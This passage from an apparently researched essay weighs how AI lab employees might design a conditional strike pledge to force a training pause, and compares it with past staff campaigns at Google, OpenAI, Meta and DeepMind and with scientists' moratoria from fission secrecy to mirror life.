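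Publishing the names when the pledge reaches its trigger also lets an employer attack the pledge. Suppose the trigger is 100 signatures and 70 people at the last lab have signed sincerely. A manager could expose all 70 by getting 30 loyal employees to sign. The organisers could reduce this danger by asking everyone to confirm in private before publishing any names. Some sincere signers would back out at that stage, but the organisers would be better off learning that before the strike than on its first morning.

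The design would let people revoke their pledges, and signers who leave a lab would be expected to do so. The draft sets no closing date, so someone who signed in January might have to stop work in November, in very different circumstances. Having pledges expire after three months would remove people who had left and give everyone else a regular chance to reconsider.

### Whether every lab must take part

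The draft requires enough signatures at all seven labs. If each lab had an independent 50% chance of getting enough, the chance that all seven would do so would be less than 1%. Less strict rules would make a strike much more likely.

| Labs that must reach their trigger | Chance if each has a 50% chance | Chance if each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.8% | 21% |
| Any five of the seven | 23% | 85% |
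| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 12.5% | 51% |
| Any two of those three | 50% | 90% |

The labs' chances would not be independent. An alarming incident could bring in signatures at every lab, which would make the strictest rule more likely to be met than it seems. But according to the draft, staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek would face more government scrutiny and perhaps punishments beyond losing their jobs. If those two labs each had only a 5% chance, the other five still had 50%, and the chances were independent, the chance of all seven reaching their triggers would be about 1 in 13,000.

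Softer rules for starting a strike leave more rival labs working. Under "any five of the seven", a strike could start without OpenAI or Anthropic, which would make little sense. "Any two of those three" would leave one leading lab free to pull ahead and hire people from the others. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes a related risk when companies call a pause: capability staff who resent it may leave and speed up another lab's work.

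For a short strike, the best compromise is probably to require commitments from staff at the three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mo Abu Baker thinks a month's slowdown needs only those three. Signers could agree to strike for a month once staff at all three had reached their triggers, and to extend the strike only if staff at xAI and Meta also reached theirs.

### How many people might join

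There appears to be no published survey on whether lab staff would strike, and surveys of what researchers believe are a poor substitute. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, according to Fortune (2026). In the 2023 survey, 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled biological weapons, according to the May draft. If worry alone were enough to make people stop work, many would have stopped already, since Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described significant worries among lab workers more than two years before the pledge was drafted.

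Staff's past actions are better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter opposing the company's work with the Pentagon. According to Lovely, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 at OpenAI had signed an earlier letter against the use of their models for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. UK staff at DeepMind went further and voted to unionise. These campaigns show that hundreds of people will sign their names against a particular use of AI, but not how many would give up pay to stop its training. Google fired 50 employees after protests in 2024, so its staff know they can lose their jobs for protesting.

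The July 2026 letter on pacing is no better as a count of likely strikers, since some of its signers are executives and others oppose a pause. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Fortune that many signers probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes, which people can share without agreeing on a demand. Many signers were also anonymous, and signing a pledge that published their names would be a much bigger commitment. But strikers could still outnumber signers, because some people who would strike may have thought the letter too weak to sign.

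The letter's signatures allow a rough guess at how many people would strike. On its first evening, it had 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. If one signer in five made the pledge, four-fifths of those kept it and nobody else joined, about 175 people would strike, or 0.7% of the three companies' staff. If half the signers made the pledge instead, about 440 would strike, or 1.7%. These assumptions are invented, but they would have to be badly wrong for a strike called in December 2026 to reach even 5% of staff. The share of researchers who strike could be higher, since the total staff includes salespeople, lawyers and many others who do no research.

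Numbers like these can change within days, as they did when OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023. A serious accident or the dismissal of a respected researcher might increase support for a pause just as quickly. Organisers would then have little time to work out how to verify signers and keep their names secret, so it would be best to build the pledge system in advance.

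## Refusals and threats by staff at AI and software companies

Employees of Google, OpenAI and Meta have tried to reverse their employers' decisions with petitions, resignations and threats to leave. A few of these campaigns succeeded, one within days. Others changed nothing, and about 50 people lost their jobs over one of them. Hardly anyone involved stopped work, so these campaigns show more about how employers respond to pressure than about what a strike would do.

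### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, partly to help choose targets. Google supplied some of the technology. In spring 2018, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for war.

About 4,000 people signed, or nearly 5% of the 85,000 who then worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Around a dozen resigned, and almost everyone else kept working normally. One exception, which Bloomberg reported that June, was a group of nine engineers in the cloud division who refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for sensitive military work. Managers postponed the feature, so this very small partial strike worked, at least for a time.

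Google's managers first defended the Maven contract, then announced in June 2018 that they would not renew it. Days later the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons meant mainly to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). In October Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. The campaign is a clear case of staff influence because employees asked for something specific and managers did it after first resisting.

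The concession cost Google little, though. Maven reportedly brought in about $15 million at first, and executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been only about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Google's withdrawal also didn't end the programme, because other contractors took over the work. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says that Maven has reportedly helped with targeting in the Iran war. A pause at a single lab could fail in the same way if other labs carried on training.

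Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. That December it announced that Gemini would power an AI service for the Pentagon's 3 million personnel. The Alphabet Workers Union expressed concern about the deal in *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025). The prohibitions had lasted less than seven years, when opponents of military AI needed them to last indefinitely, but a six-month limit on training runs would only require a company to keep its promise for six months.

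Some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped the 2018 contract, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Losing a customer's trust gives managers a reason to listen to staff, but also a reason to make the next protest harder to organise. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed a namesake, Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven and said the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

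### The threat to leave OpenAI, 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, staff were circulating a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. The signers said they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman was going to help lead. About 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed by Monday morning, and more than 700 by the end of the day.

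Staff did not have to carry out the threat, because late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. One of the old directors stayed on, so staff did not get everything they had asked for, but Altman still runs the company three years later.

The threat worked so quickly partly because Microsoft had said it had jobs for all the staff, so the directors could not expect people to back down for lack of income. If the staff had left, the board would have kept a company with almost nobody to run it, and Microsoft would have gained its researchers. Some employees later said they had never wanted to work for Microsoft, but the directors could hardly have counted on that.

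Employees also had money at stake. A pending sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares close to worthless. Investors wanted Altman back for much the same reason, and senior executives were among the first to sign. Only a few directors resisted, and they could meet the demand overnight by reappointing Altman and resigning, which everyone would be able to see.

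Staff striking for a pause would lack most of these advantages. Many of them could easily find work at a rival lab, but they would then be continuing the development they wanted to stop. A lab would therefore have less to fear from strikers who refused such work than OpenAI had from staff who were ready to rebuild the company elsewhere. A university or a government safety institute could employ strikers without that drawback, though probably not hundreds of them at close to their current pay.

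Staff who supported Altman were also protecting their shares, whereas strikers who won a long pause might reduce the value of theirs. Investors would probably side with management.

A pause campaign could make an equally simple demand, since executives can sign a promise as quickly as directors can resign. However, strikers would then return to work with only that promise, whereas OpenAI's staff got what they wanted before they had to leave.

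### The sit-ins over Project Nimbus, 2024

Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. On 16 April 2024, Google employees who wanted the company to drop the contract held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud.

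A few dozen of the roughly 180,000 people at Alphabet took part. They withheld less than a day's work, and police arrested nine who refused to leave. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 employees, 28 of them the next day. It said each had been directly involved in disruption, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

A month after the sackings, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Google did not end the contracts. About the same share of the workforce had signed the Maven petition, so 5% support cannot by itself explain why Google gave way in 2018.

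The sit-ins show how vulnerable a small group is to dismissal. Google could lose 50 of its 180,000 employees with little effect on its output. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers went on strike, sacking them all would damage the lab far more than the strike had. A manager might still dismiss a few to frighten the rest, so strikers would need to agree beforehand how to respond.

### Recording staff at Meta, 2026

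The dispute over Meta's computer-recording programme, the Model Capability Initiative, was about the employees' own data and jobs. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that the company not collect such data to train AI. It also said that staff had asked about privacy reviews but had received no completed ones. According to Gans and Landry, the signers wanted the programme cancelled or at least made optional.

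The Next Web (2026) reported in May that protesters had left flyers in meeting rooms and toilets at several of Meta's US offices, calling the company an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urging colleagues to sign. More than 1,600 people signed, about 2% of a workforce of somewhat under 80,000 at the start of the year. They do not appear to have withheld any work.

Meta's head of technology, Andrew Bosworth, told staff there was "no option to opt out" of recording on a company laptop, but in June the company let them pause it for 30 minutes at a time. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* describes this as a pause rather than an end to the tracking, since the programme continued.

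Meta then suspended the whole programme on 22 June, probably more because of a data leak than because of the petition. The company had discovered that anyone at Meta could access sensitive staff data from the programme. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* attributes the suspension to the leak, not to the employees' displeasure. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the programme as suspended in mid-September, and mentioned both the protests and the leak.

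The petition therefore seems to have led to the half-hour breaks, and the leak to the suspension. The protesters still contributed to the suspension, because they had raised privacy concerns that the leak later confirmed. Campaigners for a pause might benefit in the same way if an accident happened after staff had warned of it in writing.

### Google's Pentagon deal, 2026

In April 2026, Google employees made a demand much like the one over Maven. They asked Pichai not to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", which the company was about to do. More than 600 people signed their letter before the deal became public. The signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The total later reached about 1,000, or around 0.5% of Alphabet's staff, compared with nearly 5% for Maven. Google signed the deal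 anyway and told employees that it "proudly" works with the US military.

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and automation had weakened their leverage. They may be right, but the share of staff who signed the letter was also a tenth of the share who signed the Maven petition, and organizers had much less time to collect signatures. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

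Refusing had also become riskier for Google. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have left the business to competitors. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. In 2018 Google's managers had to weigh their employees' anger against one small contract, but eight years later they also had to consider what the government might do to the company.

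Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent the previous months trying a different approach. He judged that petitions, strikes and even a mass resignation would not work, because Google would not care about losing 100 ordinary research engineers. He thought a few stars who were hard to replace might change Pichai's mind. Turner focused on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project.

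About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose an unrestricted deal, and several senior employees indicated they would support him if he confronted Pichai. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and this reportedly made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google. But Turner found no sign that Dean threatened to leave over the deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and an internal review body. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred it to policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner resigned after Google signed the deal. Dean left that summer, but has not publicly linked his departure to the deal.

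Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal therefore remains untested. His account is more informative about pledges. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and many others signed a public promise not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Under Google's contract, its technology "should not be used for" such weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Turner thinks anyone who had made the promise should have quit, publicly renounced it or explained how they could stay and still keep it. A signer could reply that nobody had yet asked them to work on a weapon.

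A conditional strike pledge would avoid that argument if it took effect at a fixed number of signatures. But the demand could raise the same problem. If staff promised to strike when their lab did something "reckless", each of them would have to decide whether it had.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind in London have moved from writing letters to organising through a union. Their campaign is the closest any frontier lab has come to organised industrial action, although it concerns military use of AI rather than a pause. They want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

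Only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind could vote on asking Google for recognition, and 98% of those who voted were in favour. Headlines in May announced that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise, but Nolan notes that there had been no vote among employees in general. The union has not published how many members it has at DeepMind, so the result is weak evidence of the views of the 1,000 or more people it hopes to represent. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* dates the vote to April, while CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) places it in May.

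The union wrote to management on 5 May and gave it ten working days to respond. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the public body that mediates in British workplace disputes. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday".

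That wording matters because none of the campaign's main demands is about pay, hours or holiday. According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. If management is right, the unions could win recognition and still have no right to bargain over military work, let alone the size of a training run. Whether staff could lawfully strike over such demands is a separate question.

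John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny. Google says it has acted in good faith and listened both to staff who want a union and to those who oppose one. The application to the Central Arbitration Committee followed on 12 November.

On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote soon on union recognition, and that the unions needed only more votes for than against. The organisers hope that over half of the 1,200 eligible staff will vote. If 601 people voted, 301 could win the ballot, but if only those 301 went on strike, three-quarters of the office would still be at work. Recognition would therefore be weak evidence that DeepMind staff could mount a large strike.

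Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Organisers can now reach employees without relying on mailing lists that the company controls.

The campaign has also raised the possibility of covert research strikes. Computer Weekly reported in May that DeepMind staff around the world were considering them. There is no public record of such a strike, though a well-concealed one might not have left any.

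One DeepMind research engineer, Sofia Liguori, stopped work on her own. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she began a personal "sick-out", using sick leave and holiday to avoid working. She resigned in October and urged her colleagues to "stay human". She objected mainly to military contracts with the United States and Israel, but she also called racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions "a terrible idea".

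After resigning, Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them from ever sharing negative opinions about the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend existing employment contracts. So one former employee may have won a concession that will make it easier for others to speak out, but the military contracts she resigned over continue. The gag clause was embarrassing, and the company could drop it without losing revenue.

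Another DeepMind engineer handed out flyers in the London offices asking colleagues, "Is your paycheck worth this?", and urged them by email to unionise. He has brought a claim for unfair dismissal, according to BHRRC's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. He says Google wrongly concluded he had resigned after meetings with a manager. Google disputes his account.

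A union built around military contracts might not support a strike for a pause. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI threatening humanity than about contracts with war departments, and thought this concern might start a union movement there. Organisers would then have two groups of staff who distrust their employers for different reasons. A right to refuse projects on moral grounds could unite them, because staff could use it to avoid work on either weapons or frontier models.

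### When employers gave way

| Campaign | Demand | Who acted | What they withheld | Employer's response | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build technology for war | About 4,000 of 85,000 signed; around a dozen resigned | Very little; nine engineers refused one task | Let the contract lapse and published limits on military AI | Until February 2025 |
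| OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate Altman; board to resign | More than 700 of 770 | Nothing; they threatened to leave | Reinstated Altman and replaced most of the board | Yes |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | Drop the contract with Israel | A few dozen of 180,000 | Less than a day's work | Dismissed about 50 people | The contract continued |
| Meta, 2026 | Stop recording staff computers or make it optional | More than 1,600 of just under 80,000 | Nothing | Allowed 30-minute breaks, then suspended recording after a data leak | Still suspended in mid-September |
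| Google, Pentagon deal, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | About 1,000 of 190,000 | Nothing; a few resigned | Signed the deal | No concession |
| Google DeepMind UK, 2026 | End military use; allow staff to refuse projects | Unknown number of union members, in an office of 1,000 to 1,200 | Nothing collectively; Liguori took leave and later resigned | Refused voluntary recognition | Undecided |

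Employers gave way most readily when they lost little by doing so. Google could easily do without Maven's revenue in 2018, and Meta's half-hour breaks left its programme running. OpenAI's directors gave up their own power, but the alternative was to lose nearly everyone who worked there. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had always meant making controversial projects more trouble to the company than they were worth. Frontier training is worth far more to a lab than any project in the table, so strikers would have to impose much greater losses or ask for much less than a long pause.

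Support from powerful allies also helped. OpenAI's staff had investors and Microsoft on their side, whereas the employees who opposed the Pentagon deal faced a government that had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Six campaigns, four of them against Google, are too few to show how much each advantage mattered.

None of these employers faced a work stoppage by hundreds of researchers. A large strike might therefore win more than the petitions did. It might also provoke a harsher response, since Google fired people over the one protest that physically disrupted its offices.

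The 2023 threat by OpenAI's staff succeeded because they supported their chief executive against the board. That alliance would be difficult, but perhaps not impossible, to recreate. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both called for a slowdown. If staff at every leading lab pledged to strike for a short, joint limit on training, a chief executive who sincerely wanted a slowdown could point to the pledges when asking investors to accept the limit.

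## Refusals and moratoria by scientists

Since 1939, scientists have withheld results, paused experiments, turned down research money and boycotted a university because they feared what the work might lead to. These actions worked best when the scientists ran the experiments themselves and could stop them. Government projects generally continued without the scientists who refused.

### Keeping fission secret, 1939 and 1940

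In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, these might split further nuclei in a chain reaction that could drive a power station or perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject and share their results privately. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs from letters, telegrams and interviews how close Szilard came to succeeding.

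Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered the idea with "Nuts!" In March he accepted the majority's view, and the Columbia group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers on the neutrons that fission releases. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret. The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons. Nobody had yet published the number released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

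On 31 March Szilard and a friend telegraphed Joliot in Paris that the Americans were delaying their papers, and asked whether he would do the same. Joliot's team discussed it and refused, and his last cable said "my opinion is to publish now". Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the team could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. If they waited and someone else published, they would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they expected any papers passed round privately to reach Germany anyway. A news release had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced the French team's main finding first.

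On 22 April *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have prompted Soviet scientists to do the same. Executives who say that no lab can slow down alone make much the same argument as Joliot. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it, so it might help strike organisers to have their best-known supporters approach the rival labs.

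Secrecy succeeded a year later, when it no longer depended on every laboratory's consent. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked the editors of scientific journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. Once the editors agreed, Breit brought all American publication on fission under the committee's control within a few weeks, without government help. He expected to print the withheld papers later with their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit. Szilard had also proposed a fund, much like a strike fund, to compensate young physicists who gave up publishing before they had established their reputations.

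The most valuable secret was probably a measurement that Columbia had already withheld that spring. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured this later in 1940 and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. At Szilard's request, Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper describing how a reactor could produce the element later named plutonium, which gave the easiest route to a bomb.

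Szilard's plan restricted only the publication of fission research, and physicists in Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all continued their work. The plan hindered Germany because the Germans made a mistake that an unpublished American result would have corrected. Frontier labs already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so their staff would gain little by copying the plan.

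### Pauses by the people who ran the experiments

Recombinant-DNA techniques let researchers put genetic material from one organism into another. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Several of the signers worked with these techniques and were putting off the same experiments themselves.

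In February 1975 geneticists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the research could continue safely. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that they agreed to restrict their own work until safety guidelines existed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. These sorted experiments by risk and matched them to levels of laboratory safety.

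Fear of lawsuits may have done as much as conscience to produce the Asilomar guidelines, although people often describe the meeting as a model of scientists governing themselves. The historian Luis Campos says that participants began to draw up guidelines only after lawyers had mentioned liability and laboratory leaks. He told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides.

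Many molecular biology laboratories could have continued their experiments, since the techniques were spreading quickly. But most university researchers depended on public grants and would have risked losing them by defying the agency that awarded them. They also had little money to lose by waiting, since Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was not founded until April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines.

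The bird-flu pause of 2012 covered a much smaller field. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. After a public outcry, flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would stop such work for 60 days. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues define the pause as covering any research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, which left other flu research free to continue.

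The pause lasted a year. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) explains that it was meant to give governments time to review their safety rules, and many evidently needed more than 60 days. On 23 January 2013, 40 of the researchers declared that the aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. In WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013), Fouchier said that everyone who had announced the pause had signed the letter ending it.

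The same people therefore decided when the danger justified stopping and when it no longer did. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (Virology Blog, 2013) instead criticized the pause itself as an ill-conceived attempt to calm the public. Both original studies were published in full during the pause, so it delayed new experiments but did not keep the existing methods secret.

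Few laboratories had the equipment and skill for this work, and the researchers who did most of it had agreed to stop. A laboratory that had not signed, or a government with a weapons programme, could still have repeated the published experiments. By the end of the pause, NIH funding constrained the researchers more than their promise did. Kawaoka could not restart because the NIH, which funded his work, had not finished its own rules, and Fouchier could restart only the part of his work that the NIH did not fund.

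The flu researchers' pause was meant to last 60 days and lasted a year, which could give organisers of an AI strike some encouragement. But the researchers could work on other projects at full pay during that year, whereas most strikers would run out of savings or patience much sooner.

### The warning against mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Nobody can build one yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says that scientists might be able to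 in 10 to 30 years.

In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. The foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells. Ornes describes how some of the field's supporters then changed their minds. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to suspect that nobody had properly examined the danger. In February 2022 Esvelt put the argument to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that it was wrong. Relman could not fault it, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists Relman consulted.

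Over the next two years, a growing group asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared the foundation's grant, joined the effort and became convinced that the danger was real. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They recommended against research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

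Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have refused to fund such work and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. But no major scientific body had adopted one by February 2026, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who thought a ban on research leading directly to mirror life would be uncontroversial. In July, Ireland (2026) still knew of no group trying to build a mirror organism (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

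The May 2026 draft pledge for AI researchers was inspired by this episode, which its writer called a moratorium. It was less formal than that, and much easier for those who took part. A few scientists persuaded one another to give up a distant goal, and funders then made it harder for anyone else to pursue it. The scientists needed no trigger, because each could stop alone without giving a rival a valuable product. They could also keep their jobs and go on studying ordinary synthetic cells.

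The agreement does not extend to work that is useful now. Adamala and others want research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that builds proteins in a cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently, and he considers them far removed from a living organism. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubts that mirror organisms are coming soon, and told Ornes that they are "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity.

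An AI lab's next training run is more like the mirror ribosome than the mirror bacterium. Researchers might well agree that nobody should build an uncontrollable superintelligence but disagree about whether to train the next model, which would be useful and profitable and might be only a step towards superintelligence.

No one can make a complete mirror bacterium today, but that will change if the tools improve. Two scientists wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint won't be enough, because a determined group could ignore it once the technology exists.

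### Refusing to help with someone else's programme

On 4 March 1969, scientists and students at MIT stopped research for a day to protest against the use of science in war. The Vietnam War was at its height, and President Johnson had decided to deploy a missile-defence system. Students had called for a research strike, and the physicist Kurt Gottfried had rewritten their statement to make it acceptable to senior faculty (EBSCO, *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*). Fifty of them signed it in December 1968, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Founding Document*, 1968).

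Faculty and students disagreed about whether to call it a strike, because some found the word too confrontational. Inside Higher Ed reports that they settled on a one-day stoppage to discuss science's part in the war effort and what scientists could do to end the war. According to a book review republished by Bunk, many professors thought a strike would be aimed at the university as much as at the government. They persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, which removed most of the threat. Protesters find it hard to put pressure on an employer who has approved the protest, and staff who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing may have found the same.

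The stoppage on 4 March lasted one day, and American troops stayed in Vietnam for another four years. Its clearest result was the Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group that the faculty founded to organise the day. By 2009 the group had 80,000 members and 130 staff, according to Physics Today's *In profile* (2009). A short AI strike might also achieve more by creating a lasting organisation than by delaying research.

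Physicists tried a longer refusal in the 1980s, after President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985 scientists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), to "neither solicit nor accept SDI funds". The signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and argued that anyone who took its money would lend it their university's good name just when its managers needed prestigious institutions to win over Congress.

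By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and the organisers counted majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985. Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* reprints a report that the signers included 57% of professors in the country's top 20 physics departments. About 5% of the labs' staff signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, which required no sacrifice.

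However, the programme often did not need the people who signed. An SDI official pointed out that very little of the research was basic science, and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed. Physics Today reported that between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts. A recruiting drive aimed at universities and small businesses in spring 1985 quickly brought in about 3,000 inquiries. Many of the physicists who signed probably gave up nothing, because they would never have applied for the money.

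There is little sign that the pledge slowed the programme. Physics Today noted in June 1986 that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed. The programme continued until 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The pledge was also meant to tell the public that scientists did not think the shield would work, the physicist Philip Anderson said in 1985, according to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. In January that year, 62% of Americans in one poll thought it could work. In November, after months of campaigning, 58% still did.

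A poll of 549 physicists, paid for by the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggests that the pledge went further than many of them thought necessary. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Some opponents of the programme also disliked the pressure on colleagues. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution in restricting university research. At Cornell, some campaigners had wanted to ban SDI work from the campus but dropped the idea.

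The pledge worked least well for people in government and industrial laboratories. They had little control over who funded their work, so promising to refuse SDI money could mean promising to resign. Anderson and about a dozen other scientists therefore sponsored a separate statement for them, *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

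### The boycott of a Korean university

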